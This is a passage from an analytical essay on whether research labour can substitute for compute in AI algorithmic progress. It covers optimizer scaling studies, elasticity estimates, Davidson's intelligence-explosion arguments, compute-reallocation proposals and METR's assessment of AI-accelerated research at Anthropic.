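No run in that study's main grid used more than 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about as much as training the original big Transformer. One full set of such runs takes roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about two days on eight H800s at the speed assumed earlier. DeepMind's experiments took about 10²³ FLOP. Porian and colleagues already knew the answer, and they needed more than 900 runs to separate the causes. Still, OpenAI had enough compute in 2020 to find the better rule with a more careful study of the same size.

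### An optimizer whose gain may shrink

Some gains appear to shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, including Muon. Earlier papers had claimed that some of the ten could train models up to twice as fast as AdamW, but much of that speedup came from poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

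With careful tuning, the best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. If that prediction is right, a small lab that adopted Muon based on its own small tests would gain nothing from it in a large model.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disagree and attribute the shrinking gains to settings that don't suit the larger models. Their method adjusts the learning rate so that each training step changes a layer's output by a similar amount regardless of the layer's width, and it weakens weight decay as width grows. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4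 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were incorrect.

Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls slowly as compute grows. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute, as much as the whole gain in dispute. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. If their predictions for Muon were slightly worse, that could explain some of the decline.

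Neither study establishes what happens in a model a thousand times larger. Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but did not train a second K2 with AdamW for comparison. A rich lab could train models with both optimizers at 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP, but a lab that can't afford those runs would have to decide which of the two academic papers to believe.

### What a scaling study can reveal

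A lab can still notice that a gain changes with size without doing a large run, by testing the method at several small sizes and looking at the trend. Gundlach and colleagues did this. If their extrapolation is sound, eight old GPUs were enough to discover that the Transformer scales better than the LSTM. Otherwise, the main evidence for large gains that depend on scale is much weaker.

A trend as strong as the Transformer's is easy to detect. Over a hundredfold range of compute, the gain would rise 3.6-fold, while Reflection treats differences of up to 5% as noise. But the gain from switching from the retro to the modern Transformer would rise by only about a fifth over the same range, so a small tuning error could hide the increase.

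Tom Davidson, who studies the possible effects of automating AI research, had made a version of this reply by 2025, arguing that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress had not slowed even though few labs could afford the largest runs. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, answered in a guest article for Epoch AI that "small" now means something different at a leading lab. An experiment on hundreds of H100s is small compared with a final run, but most independent researchers could never afford it.

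Some methods also show no trend to extrapolate until the model is capable enough. In reinforcement learning, a model has to get some answers right before training can reward them. If every model on a scaling ladder fails every question, the lab can't predict how a larger one would do. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, though the same idea became important for models the size of GPT-4. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, but found no study that measures it cleanly across model sizes.

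Loss curves can also miss failures that appear only in large runs, such as the exploding attention scores Moonshot encountered when using Muon. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A scaling study therefore helps a small lab most with pretraining changes that lower the loss smoothly, and least with stability and reinforcement learning.

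### Davidson's reply about short intervals

In a second reply, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that gains grow with scale but argues that the effect is small over the periods that matter. Davidson considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed roughly constant. Past progress may be a poor guide here because labs were also increasing their training compute, which made existing methods look better and better.

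He illustrates the size of the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the company calculates a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should test its 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

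The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. A comparison of today's methods with the LSTM spans more than a decade of growth in compute, while a company's comparison of its methods with last year's spans only one year. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over such short intervals, and concludes that scale dependence is probably not a significant obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

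The published exponents give a rough check on Davidson's example. If the advantage of the 2026 methods over the 2025 ones grew with compute as steeply as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, tripling the compute would raise the measured gain about 1.5-fold. A measured gain of 3.3 would then be about 2.2 at constant compute, close to his 2.5. Most yearly changes probably depend less on scale than the switch to the Transformer did, so the true correction may be smaller. But nobody outside the companies knows how they measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the figures.

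His argument is about one lab over time. It applies less to two labs with very different budgets, because a tenfold gap in compute does not depend on how often each lab measures its progress.

### Finding a method and profiting from it

People who say the best methods depend on compute may mean that a lab needs large runs to find these methods, or just that it needs large runs to benefit much from them. Only the first would give a rich lab an advantage in discovering them.

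The evidence for the second claim is fairly good. According to the fits, ten times the compute reduces the loss above the floor by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer. So when both labs switch to the Transformer, the one with ten times the compute pulls further ahead, even if the other lab invented the architecture.

The size of the rich lab's lead depends on which architecture is used to measure it. Before the switch to Transformers, the lead is tenfold. Afterwards, an LSTM would need about 24 times as much compute to match the rich lab's model as to match the poorer lab's, so the lead grows to 24-fold in LSTM compute but stays tenfold in Transformer compute. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of increasingly large models, all built with the same methods, improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.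 Some of a rich lab's apparently faster algorithmic progress may therefore come from using the same methods in larger runs.

The evidence for the first claim is weaker. The Transformer was already better in its first small experiments, and tiny models can reproduce the Chinchilla rule. Sanderson and colleagues themselves say researchers may often first identify compute-dependent methods in smaller experiments. Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, makes the stronger claim that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, but the team's experiments used models far too small to test it.

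The historical record leaves out methods that did badly in small tests and were never tested at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods reduce performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. A lab with enough compute to discover such a method might not publish it, and labs with less compute would have little reason to look for one.

A gain that grows with scale is also easier to notice in larger runs. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. Researchers could miss the smaller gain when comparing against a well-tuned baseline, but would notice the larger one even in a careless test. Forethought argues on similar grounds that a lab with more compute needs less research taste to recognise such methods.

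For a lab with less compute, this would often mean a delay rather than a permanent barrier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute and its compute grows at that rate, it will be able to run the leader's current experiments after about 20 months.

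## How far can researchers make up for missing compute?

A lab that can't get more chips may still be able to hire more researchers. They could help by designing better experiments, catching bugs sooner and learning more from small runs, or they could end up waiting for the same GPUs as the existing staff.

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. One of the simplest is the Cobb-Douglas form:

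pace of progress = k × Lᵃ × Cᵇ,

where L is research labour, C is research compute and k is a constant. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which supplied the exponent in the two-lab model, sets a to 0.55 and b to 0.45. With these values, ten times the labour makes a lab 3.5 times as fast. The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, and many people doubt that.

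### Substitutes and complements

A more general formula leaves the matter open:

pace of progress = k × (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

This version gives the two inputs equal weight and measures each as a multiple of what the lab has now. Here ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a lab with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how fast the lab can make progress. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas with both exponents at 0.5.

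The table shows what the formula implies for a lab that hires without getting more chips. The last column gives the staff the lab would need to keep pace with a rival that has ten times as much compute, as a multiple of the rival's staff.

| Elasticity σ | Pace with ten times the staff | Pace with unlimited staff | Staff needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit | 2.5 times |
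| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit | 10 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times | 81 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 5 times | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | Impossible |
| 0 | No change | No change | Impossible |

At an elasticity of 0.7, the smaller lab would reach only half its rival's pace even with unlimited staff. Elasticities of 0.83 and 1 would be hard to tell apart in practice, because ten times the staff makes the lab about three times as fast in either case. But matching the rival takes 10 times the staff at an elasticity of 1 and 81 times at 0.83.

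### Where the exponents come from

Greenblatt chose his exponents by judgement rather than measuring them. He gives them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about how much a 2026 Anthropic model speeds up Anthropic's staff. He considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for either exponent, and offers the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

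That range is wide. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute needs 2.7 times the labour to keep up if the exponent on compute is 0.3, and 215 times if it is 0.7. The exponent has much less effect on the gap in methods between the two labs in the earlier model, which after one year is 1.7-fold with the low exponent and 2.4-fold with the high one.

Labour in Greenblatt's formula also includes how fast the existing staff work. Ten times as many people are worth much less than the same people working ten times as fast, because new staff duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that limits on dividing and recombining work could cap progress even with millions of virtual researchers. If ten times the people are worth only about three times the speed (the square root of ten), then under Greenblatt's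 exponents the lab with a tenth of the compute needs 43 times its rival's headcount to keep up, which is more than any lab could hire.

Anthropic seems to expect less from extra labour than Greenblatt does. It reported a fourfold productivity gain from the model and estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times that, or about a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research puts the requirement at about 5.3-fold, assuming that better methods account for two-thirds of progress and larger training runs for the rest. Under the same assumption, a 40-fold requirement would mean a labour exponent of about 0.25. But Greenblatt complains that Anthropic never explained what its productivity figure measures, so the two estimates may not be comparable.

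In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate the exponent on compute from how labs divide their research spending. A lab that spends its money well gets as much from its last dollar of compute as from its last dollar of salaries. If compute takes up twice as much of the budget as labour, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more labour, so it should also bring twice the gain. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes up between 59% and 75% of the budget, and use 0.67 as the exponent. At that value, a tenfold compute advantage makes a lab 4.7 times as fast, and a lab without that advantage needs about 100 times the labour to keep up.

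This method assumes that labs can buy as many chips as they want at the going price. If they can't, an extra chip is worth more to them than it costs, and the true exponent is higher than the spending share. But investors may have pushed labs to buy more compute than their researchers could use well, which would make the true exponent lower.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that experiment compute is the only input that matters for algorithmic progress, partly to keep the model simple. This is equivalent to a labour exponent of zero, which means that hiring more researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress.

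All these estimates are for a lab whose researchers don't use much compute. A forum commenter on Henry Josephson's article for Epoch AI guessed that with a fixed team of human researchers, a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress about twofold, which matches Greenblatt's exponent. If AI systems did all the research, the commenter expected the same cut to slow progress about 3.5-fold, because the lab could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. A 3.5-fold slowdown implies an exponent of about 0.78. With that exponent, a lab with ten times the compute would progress about six times as fast, compared with 2.8 times in the two-lab model.

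### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what labs bought. This elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so if the two are good substitutes, labs should have bought much more compute per employee.

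The data contain 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which indicates that they are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then changed only their measure of research compute, from FLOP to the number of experiments near the size of the lab's largest training runs that the lab could pay for. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

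An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Salaries stay constant while the price of a FLOP falls tenfold. Each lab buys 100 times as much research compute per employee, and its final runs also become 100 times as large. If compute is measured in FLOP, a 100-fold rise in purchases alongside a tenfold fall in price gives an elasticity of 2. But an experiment at 1% of the size of a final run now takes 100 times as many FLOP, so it costs ten times as much. Labs still buy the same number of these experiments per employee, as if nothing could replace them, so the elasticity measured this way is zero.

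The result depends on whether experiments have to grow with the final run. If a lab can learn what it needs from runs of 10²² FLOP whatever the size of its final model, cheaper chips let it run a growing number of useful experiments, and the first answer is more accurate. If its experiments need at least, say, a hundredth of the final run's compute, the second is more accurate. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first, FLOP-based version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. It did change, which is evidence against the first version but does not show that the second is right.

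The second estimate also has a serious data problem. Nobody outside the labs knew how much compute they had used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. This assumption fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs the estimate needs to measure. They acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

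The ratio looks far too low. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs in 2024. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the results would not be affected, because the method uses only changes. But if labs used to spend little on experiments and now spend most of their research budget on them, both estimates could be off.

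Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar each time:

| Version | Counting FLOP | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

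The 0.89 is below 1, so in that version the inputs are weak complements, but neither this figure nor the estimate for 2020 onwards is precise enough to rule out 1. Labs may also have bought more compute per employee mainly because they had learned that larger models work better, and only in small part because prices fell. In that case, neither column measures how well researchers can replace chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on a related question, cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute could slow progress, and leaves the problem to later work.

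### Counting near-frontier experiments

For a lab with few chips, it also matters whether experiments have to be near the lab's own frontier or a larger lab's. The table uses figures from Denain and Wu to show how much difference this makes. It divides each company's spending outside final runs over about a year by 1% of OpenAI's spending on final runs and, separately, by 1% of the company's own.

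| Company | Experiments at 1% of OpenAI's final runs | Experiments at 1% of its own final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 940 | 940 |
| Z.ai | 39 | 710 |
| MiniMax | 23 | 340 |

MiniMax could run about a fortieth as many experiments as OpenAI by OpenAI's standard, but about a third as many by its own. Z.ai could run about three-quarters as many by its own standard.

If a lab needs near-frontier experiments to find new methods, making both its experiments and its final runs ten times as large won't help it find them faster, because it still has the same number of experiments near its frontier. A lab with a tenth of the compute for both would keep up, as long as it accepted models a tenth of the size. This complicates the usual reading of the near-zero elasticity as evidence that compute matters a great deal.

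More efficient methods don't give a lab more near-frontier experiments, because they improve the final run as much as the experiments. Better extrapolation from small runs does help. If a lab can trust results from runs a thousandth of the final size instead of a hundredth, it gets ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips. Finding out how far to trust small runs may therefore be the best use of extra researchers at a lab that can't buy more compute.

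Tom Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argues that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago. He attributes the drop to the largest training runs growing much faster than the total supply of AI compute.

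The argument has some weak points. A single lab could have kept its number of experiments constant by spending more, even as the world's total fell. Labs also hired many more researchers over the same period, which could have hidden a slowdown. With an elasticity of 0.7 and a constant number of experiments, ten times the effective labour would still have made progress 2.4 times as fast. Existing measurements of algorithmic progress are also too uncertain to rule out a moderate slowdown. In a later online discussion, Davidson accepted that his case is weaker against this version of the objection than against the one that counts raw compute.

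### Davidson's other replies

Davidson's article considers a software intelligence explosion, in which research labour would grow by many orders of magnitude while compute stayed fixed. Epoch AI had argued that a lack of compute might soon stop such an explosion. It gave the example of an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which economists had estimated between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that at about this value, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it did when the article was written, however many AI researchers worked on it.

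Davidson thinks the ceiling is implausibly low. Other economic estimates imply maximum speeds from 2 to about 100 times the current pace, and he considers anything below 10 implausible. He argues that with unlimited and extremely capable researchers, a lab could optimise every part of its software, run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and come up with much better ideas. A washing-machine factory has fewer such options. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This rests on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what such a workforce could do, so a sceptic can still accept the lower ceiling.

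Several of his other points also apply to an ordinary lab that is short of chips. Elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, because organisations need time to rearrange their work around the input they have more of. DeepSeek and Moonshot may be examples, since both spent several years building their research around limited compute. A lab that suddenly lost half its chips would probably cope less well than a lab that had never had them.

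Economic estimates also measure the number of workers but not their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. In the two-lab model, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute is 2.8 times slower, so an exceptional team could more than make up for its missing chips. But eight guesses are weak evidence, the question was about researchers with a leading lab's compute, and the leading labs compete for the same people and pay more.

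He adds that a lab needs only one good way to make progress. If training experiments require too much compute, it can work on data or on scaffolding, the software built around a model so that it can use tools and plan longer tasks. This would help a lab that wants a useful product, but it would do less for a lab whose pretraining methods have fallen behind.

Even without a ceiling, a shortage of compute can stop a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double once. From their growth figures for OpenAI, they get about 0.95, close to the value of 1 above which progress would keep accelerating. That figure assumes that labour and compute grow together. If compute is fixed and has an exponent of 0.67, only a third of the effect remains, about 0.3, which is too low for progress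 to keep accelerating. Davidson nevertheless sees a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year without more hardware.

### What researchers expected from abundant labour

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each of their colleagues. The company would have 900 times as much research labour and enough extra compute to run the copies. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

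Most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a shortage of compute was already holding research back, with a backlog of jobs. They expected small experiments to speed up most, because these mainly involve writing code. Larger runs would gain less, because teams have usually found the bugs in small runs already.

They disagreed about whether choosing experiments better would help much. One of them thought that good researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Others pointed to experiments that answer the wrong question, or suggested that most of the value comes from a few exceptional experiments, which a better team might find more often. One thought that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for particular tasks) uses so little compute that progress on it is limited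 by talent rather than chips.

If 900 times the labour makes progress twice as fast, the formula with equal weights gives an elasticity of 0.5, and if it makes progress 20 times as fast, about 0.93. Both values are below 1, so the interviews suggest that labour and compute are complements. But the values cover nearly the whole range in dispute, from a ceiling of 2 on the speed-up to one in the thousands. The interviewees were also guessing about AI progress as a whole, in a scenario where the supply of compute kept growing as usual. Forethought recruited the five interviewees through its interviewers' professional contacts and describes them as most representative of researchers who expect rapid progress.

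If the low end of that range is right, 900 times the labour only doubles the pace, and a small lab could not realistically hire enough people to offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

### Giving researchers random budgets

Company data and expert guesses leave so much open that Ho and Whitfill proposed in November 2025 that researchers run experiments on the research process. The most direct experiment would randomly assign people different compute budgets and compare how much they improved a method, which would separate the effect of compute from that of talent.

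Such a trial could in principle measure the exponent. If one group had ten times the other's budget, it should make about twice as much progress at an exponent of 0.3, and five times as much at 0.7. But a few methods account for most of the gains, so one lucky discovery could decide the result unless many teams took part. A short trial would also miss the slower adjustment Davidson describes, as people learn over months or years to work with fewer chips.

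*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also suggests testing how well methods from small runs carry over to large ones, which would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates. If small runs are reliable, labs don't need near-frontier experiments and the first estimate looks more plausible. The paper acknowledges that testing a method at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier run. Only a few companies could do it, and they have little reason to publish the results.

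A third experiment would separate the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms. Outsiders could also check, without new experiments, whether most progress comes from compute-rich labs or from the same few people wherever they work.

### Slowing AI down by moving compute

The exponent also determines how well governments or companies could slow AI progress by restricting research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and move much of that compute away from making models more capable. This would limit all the compute a company spends on capabilities, rather than the compute behind a single method, as Barnett's caps do.

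Their illustration shows the percentage of a company's compute in each category:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66 | 20 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The capabilities category includes experiments, final training runs, data generation and the AI agents that help with this work. It also includes customer conversations that the company later trains on. The "before" figures are invented, but they look realistic for a leading lab, since Anthropic estimated that less than a third of its compute bill in early 2026 went to serving customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how it allocates compute.

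After the change, the company has 30% as much compute for capabilities as before. With an exponent of 0.45, its methods would improve at 58% of the former rate. An exponent of 0.3 gives 70%, and Ho and Whitfill's 0.67 gives 45%. If AI agents do most of the research, the company also loses researchers, and the forum commenter's estimate implies about 40%. So a 70% cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress by between 30% and 60%. Overall AI progress would slow even more, because the company would also have less compute for final runs.

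This calculation compares the company with itself at the same total compute, but total compute is growing quickly. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, 20% of its compute would equal what 66% was about ten months earlier. Holding the share at 20% would therefore keep the company permanently about ten months behind the research compute it would otherwise have had, but wouldn't stop its research from speeding up. The extra compute for customers might also bring in money for more chips and shorten the delay.

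Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The same rough calculation using Anthropic's growth gives 13 months. They say a year is probably too short to prevent the dangers they have in mind, and that governments should use the time to agree on more lasting rules. Tadepalli thinks the case for restricting research compute is stronger if additional chips, and not only AI assistance, explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

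## What changed when AI agents began running the experiments

If a lab's research labour suddenly becomes plentiful while its chip supply grows at the usual rate, the lab should speed up at first and then have to wait for experiments. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, have created something close to this situation.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

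Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, estimated how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the other half. Under these assumptions, a Cobb-Douglas formula multiplies each researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The figure could be about 2 if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with it.

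In Greenblatt's formula, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make a lab 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's total compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year, and if research compute rises at the same rate, a year's growth multiplies research input by 1.9. By mid-2026, coding agents had therefore added about as much to Anthropic's research as an ordinary year of compute growth.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

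METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure the effect on progress itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

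The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

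When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

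METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is very unsure of this figure and thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site, reports that METR saw no significant bottlenecks in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Both conclusions could hold even if Anthropic increased its experiment compute unusually fast over the past year.

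Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

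The result still surprised people who had modelled the question carefully. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a probability below 4% of such a large effect by November 2026.

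### What a doubling implies about compute limits

Doubling a lab's overall progress requires more than doubling the pace of its research. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if training runs keep growing at their old rate, better methods have to make up the whole difference. To double the total, methods must improve three times as fast if they account for half of normal progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

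If labour and compute matter equally in finding those methods, and compute has not grown faster than usual, researchers must have become 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra suggests they may now be about 10 times as fast, because a lab that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

The formula with equal weights on labour and compute shows what other elasticities of substitution would require. The table assumes that research compute stayed on its old path.

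| Elasticity | Labour speed-up for methods to improve twice as fast | For three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.83 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| 0.7 | 5.4 times | 26 times |
| 0.5 | Unlimited labour | Impossible |

An elasticity of 0.5 is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's main estimate. An elasticity of 0.7 fits reasonably well if staff work about 12 times as fast, so the lab's pace may still have a ceiling.

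Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, comes to a similar conclusion. He argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, under which faster growth in labour alone should have made little difference. He still thinks compute could become the limit a bit later, which he says was always the most plausible version of the bottleneck view.

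The low end of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, rules out much less. It would require methods to improve about 1.5 times as fast, which is possible even at an elasticity of 0.5 with three or four times the labour.

Davidson's inference also depends on his claim, made in a footnote, that only labour has accelerated while compute has kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic's research compute also grew faster, the speed-up is much weaker evidence of how well labour can replace chips, because the lab had more of both.

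### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reasons to increase its research compute, and that some of what METR attributes to AI should therefore be attributed to compute.

Suppose AI makes every researcher at a lab twice as productive. In Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, the lab becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast if its research compute stays the same. An additional chip also becomes worth 46% more, because the researchers have more ideas to test on it. If chip prices stay the same, the lab should buy more chips until an additional one is again worth only its price. In the formula, this happens when research compute has also doubled, which makes the lab twice as fast as it was originally.

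The doubling in speed comes from multiplying 2^0.55 by 2^0.45, so on a logarithmic scale labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI:

| Source | Share of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| More productive researchers | 44% |
| More research compute | 36% |
| Other factors | 20% |

AI's share is now below half. METR had not attributed the last 20% to AI, and Tadepalli concedes that leaving it unexplained is messy.

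The interviews with Anthropic staff give some support to this account. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another was running many more experiments in parallel. A third said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code," and researchers in that position would want more chips.

The split also depends on the exponents. If labour had an exponent of 0.9 and compute only 0.1, AI would account for 72% of the whole acceleration, close to METR's figure. Tadepalli thinks these exponents are implausible because, by Epoch AI's estimates, labs spend less on staff than on research compute. Ho and Whitfill's exponent of 0.67 on compute, which also comes from spending shares, would reduce AI's share to about 26%.

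### The price of an extra chip

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last, which he accepts is probably false. A lab can get more research compute by buying chips, which are in short supply, or by taking chips from final training runs and customers.

Taking compute away from customers would be expensive. Anthropic's share-offering figures suggest that each dollar of compute spent on serving customers brought in roughly $6 or more in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The company could start by giving up its least profitable customers, but the cost would rise as it moved on to more profitable ones.

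The next table uses a rising price in Greenblatt's formula. The assumptions are again that AI makes researchers twice as productive and that factors unrelated to AI or compute account for 20% of the acceleration.

| Rise in marginal cost with each doubling of research compute | Research compute after adjustment | Pace of research | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 44% |
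| 15% | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 50% |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 57% |
| 100% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 150% | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 64% |
| No extra compute available at any price | 1.0 times | 1.5 times | 80% |

AI's share goes back above half if the marginal cost rises by more than about 15% with each doubling, a modest increase for a company competing with other labs for the same chips. Tadepalli's headline claim is therefore fragile. His broader point holds up better, since compute still gets a noticeable part of the credit in every row except the last.

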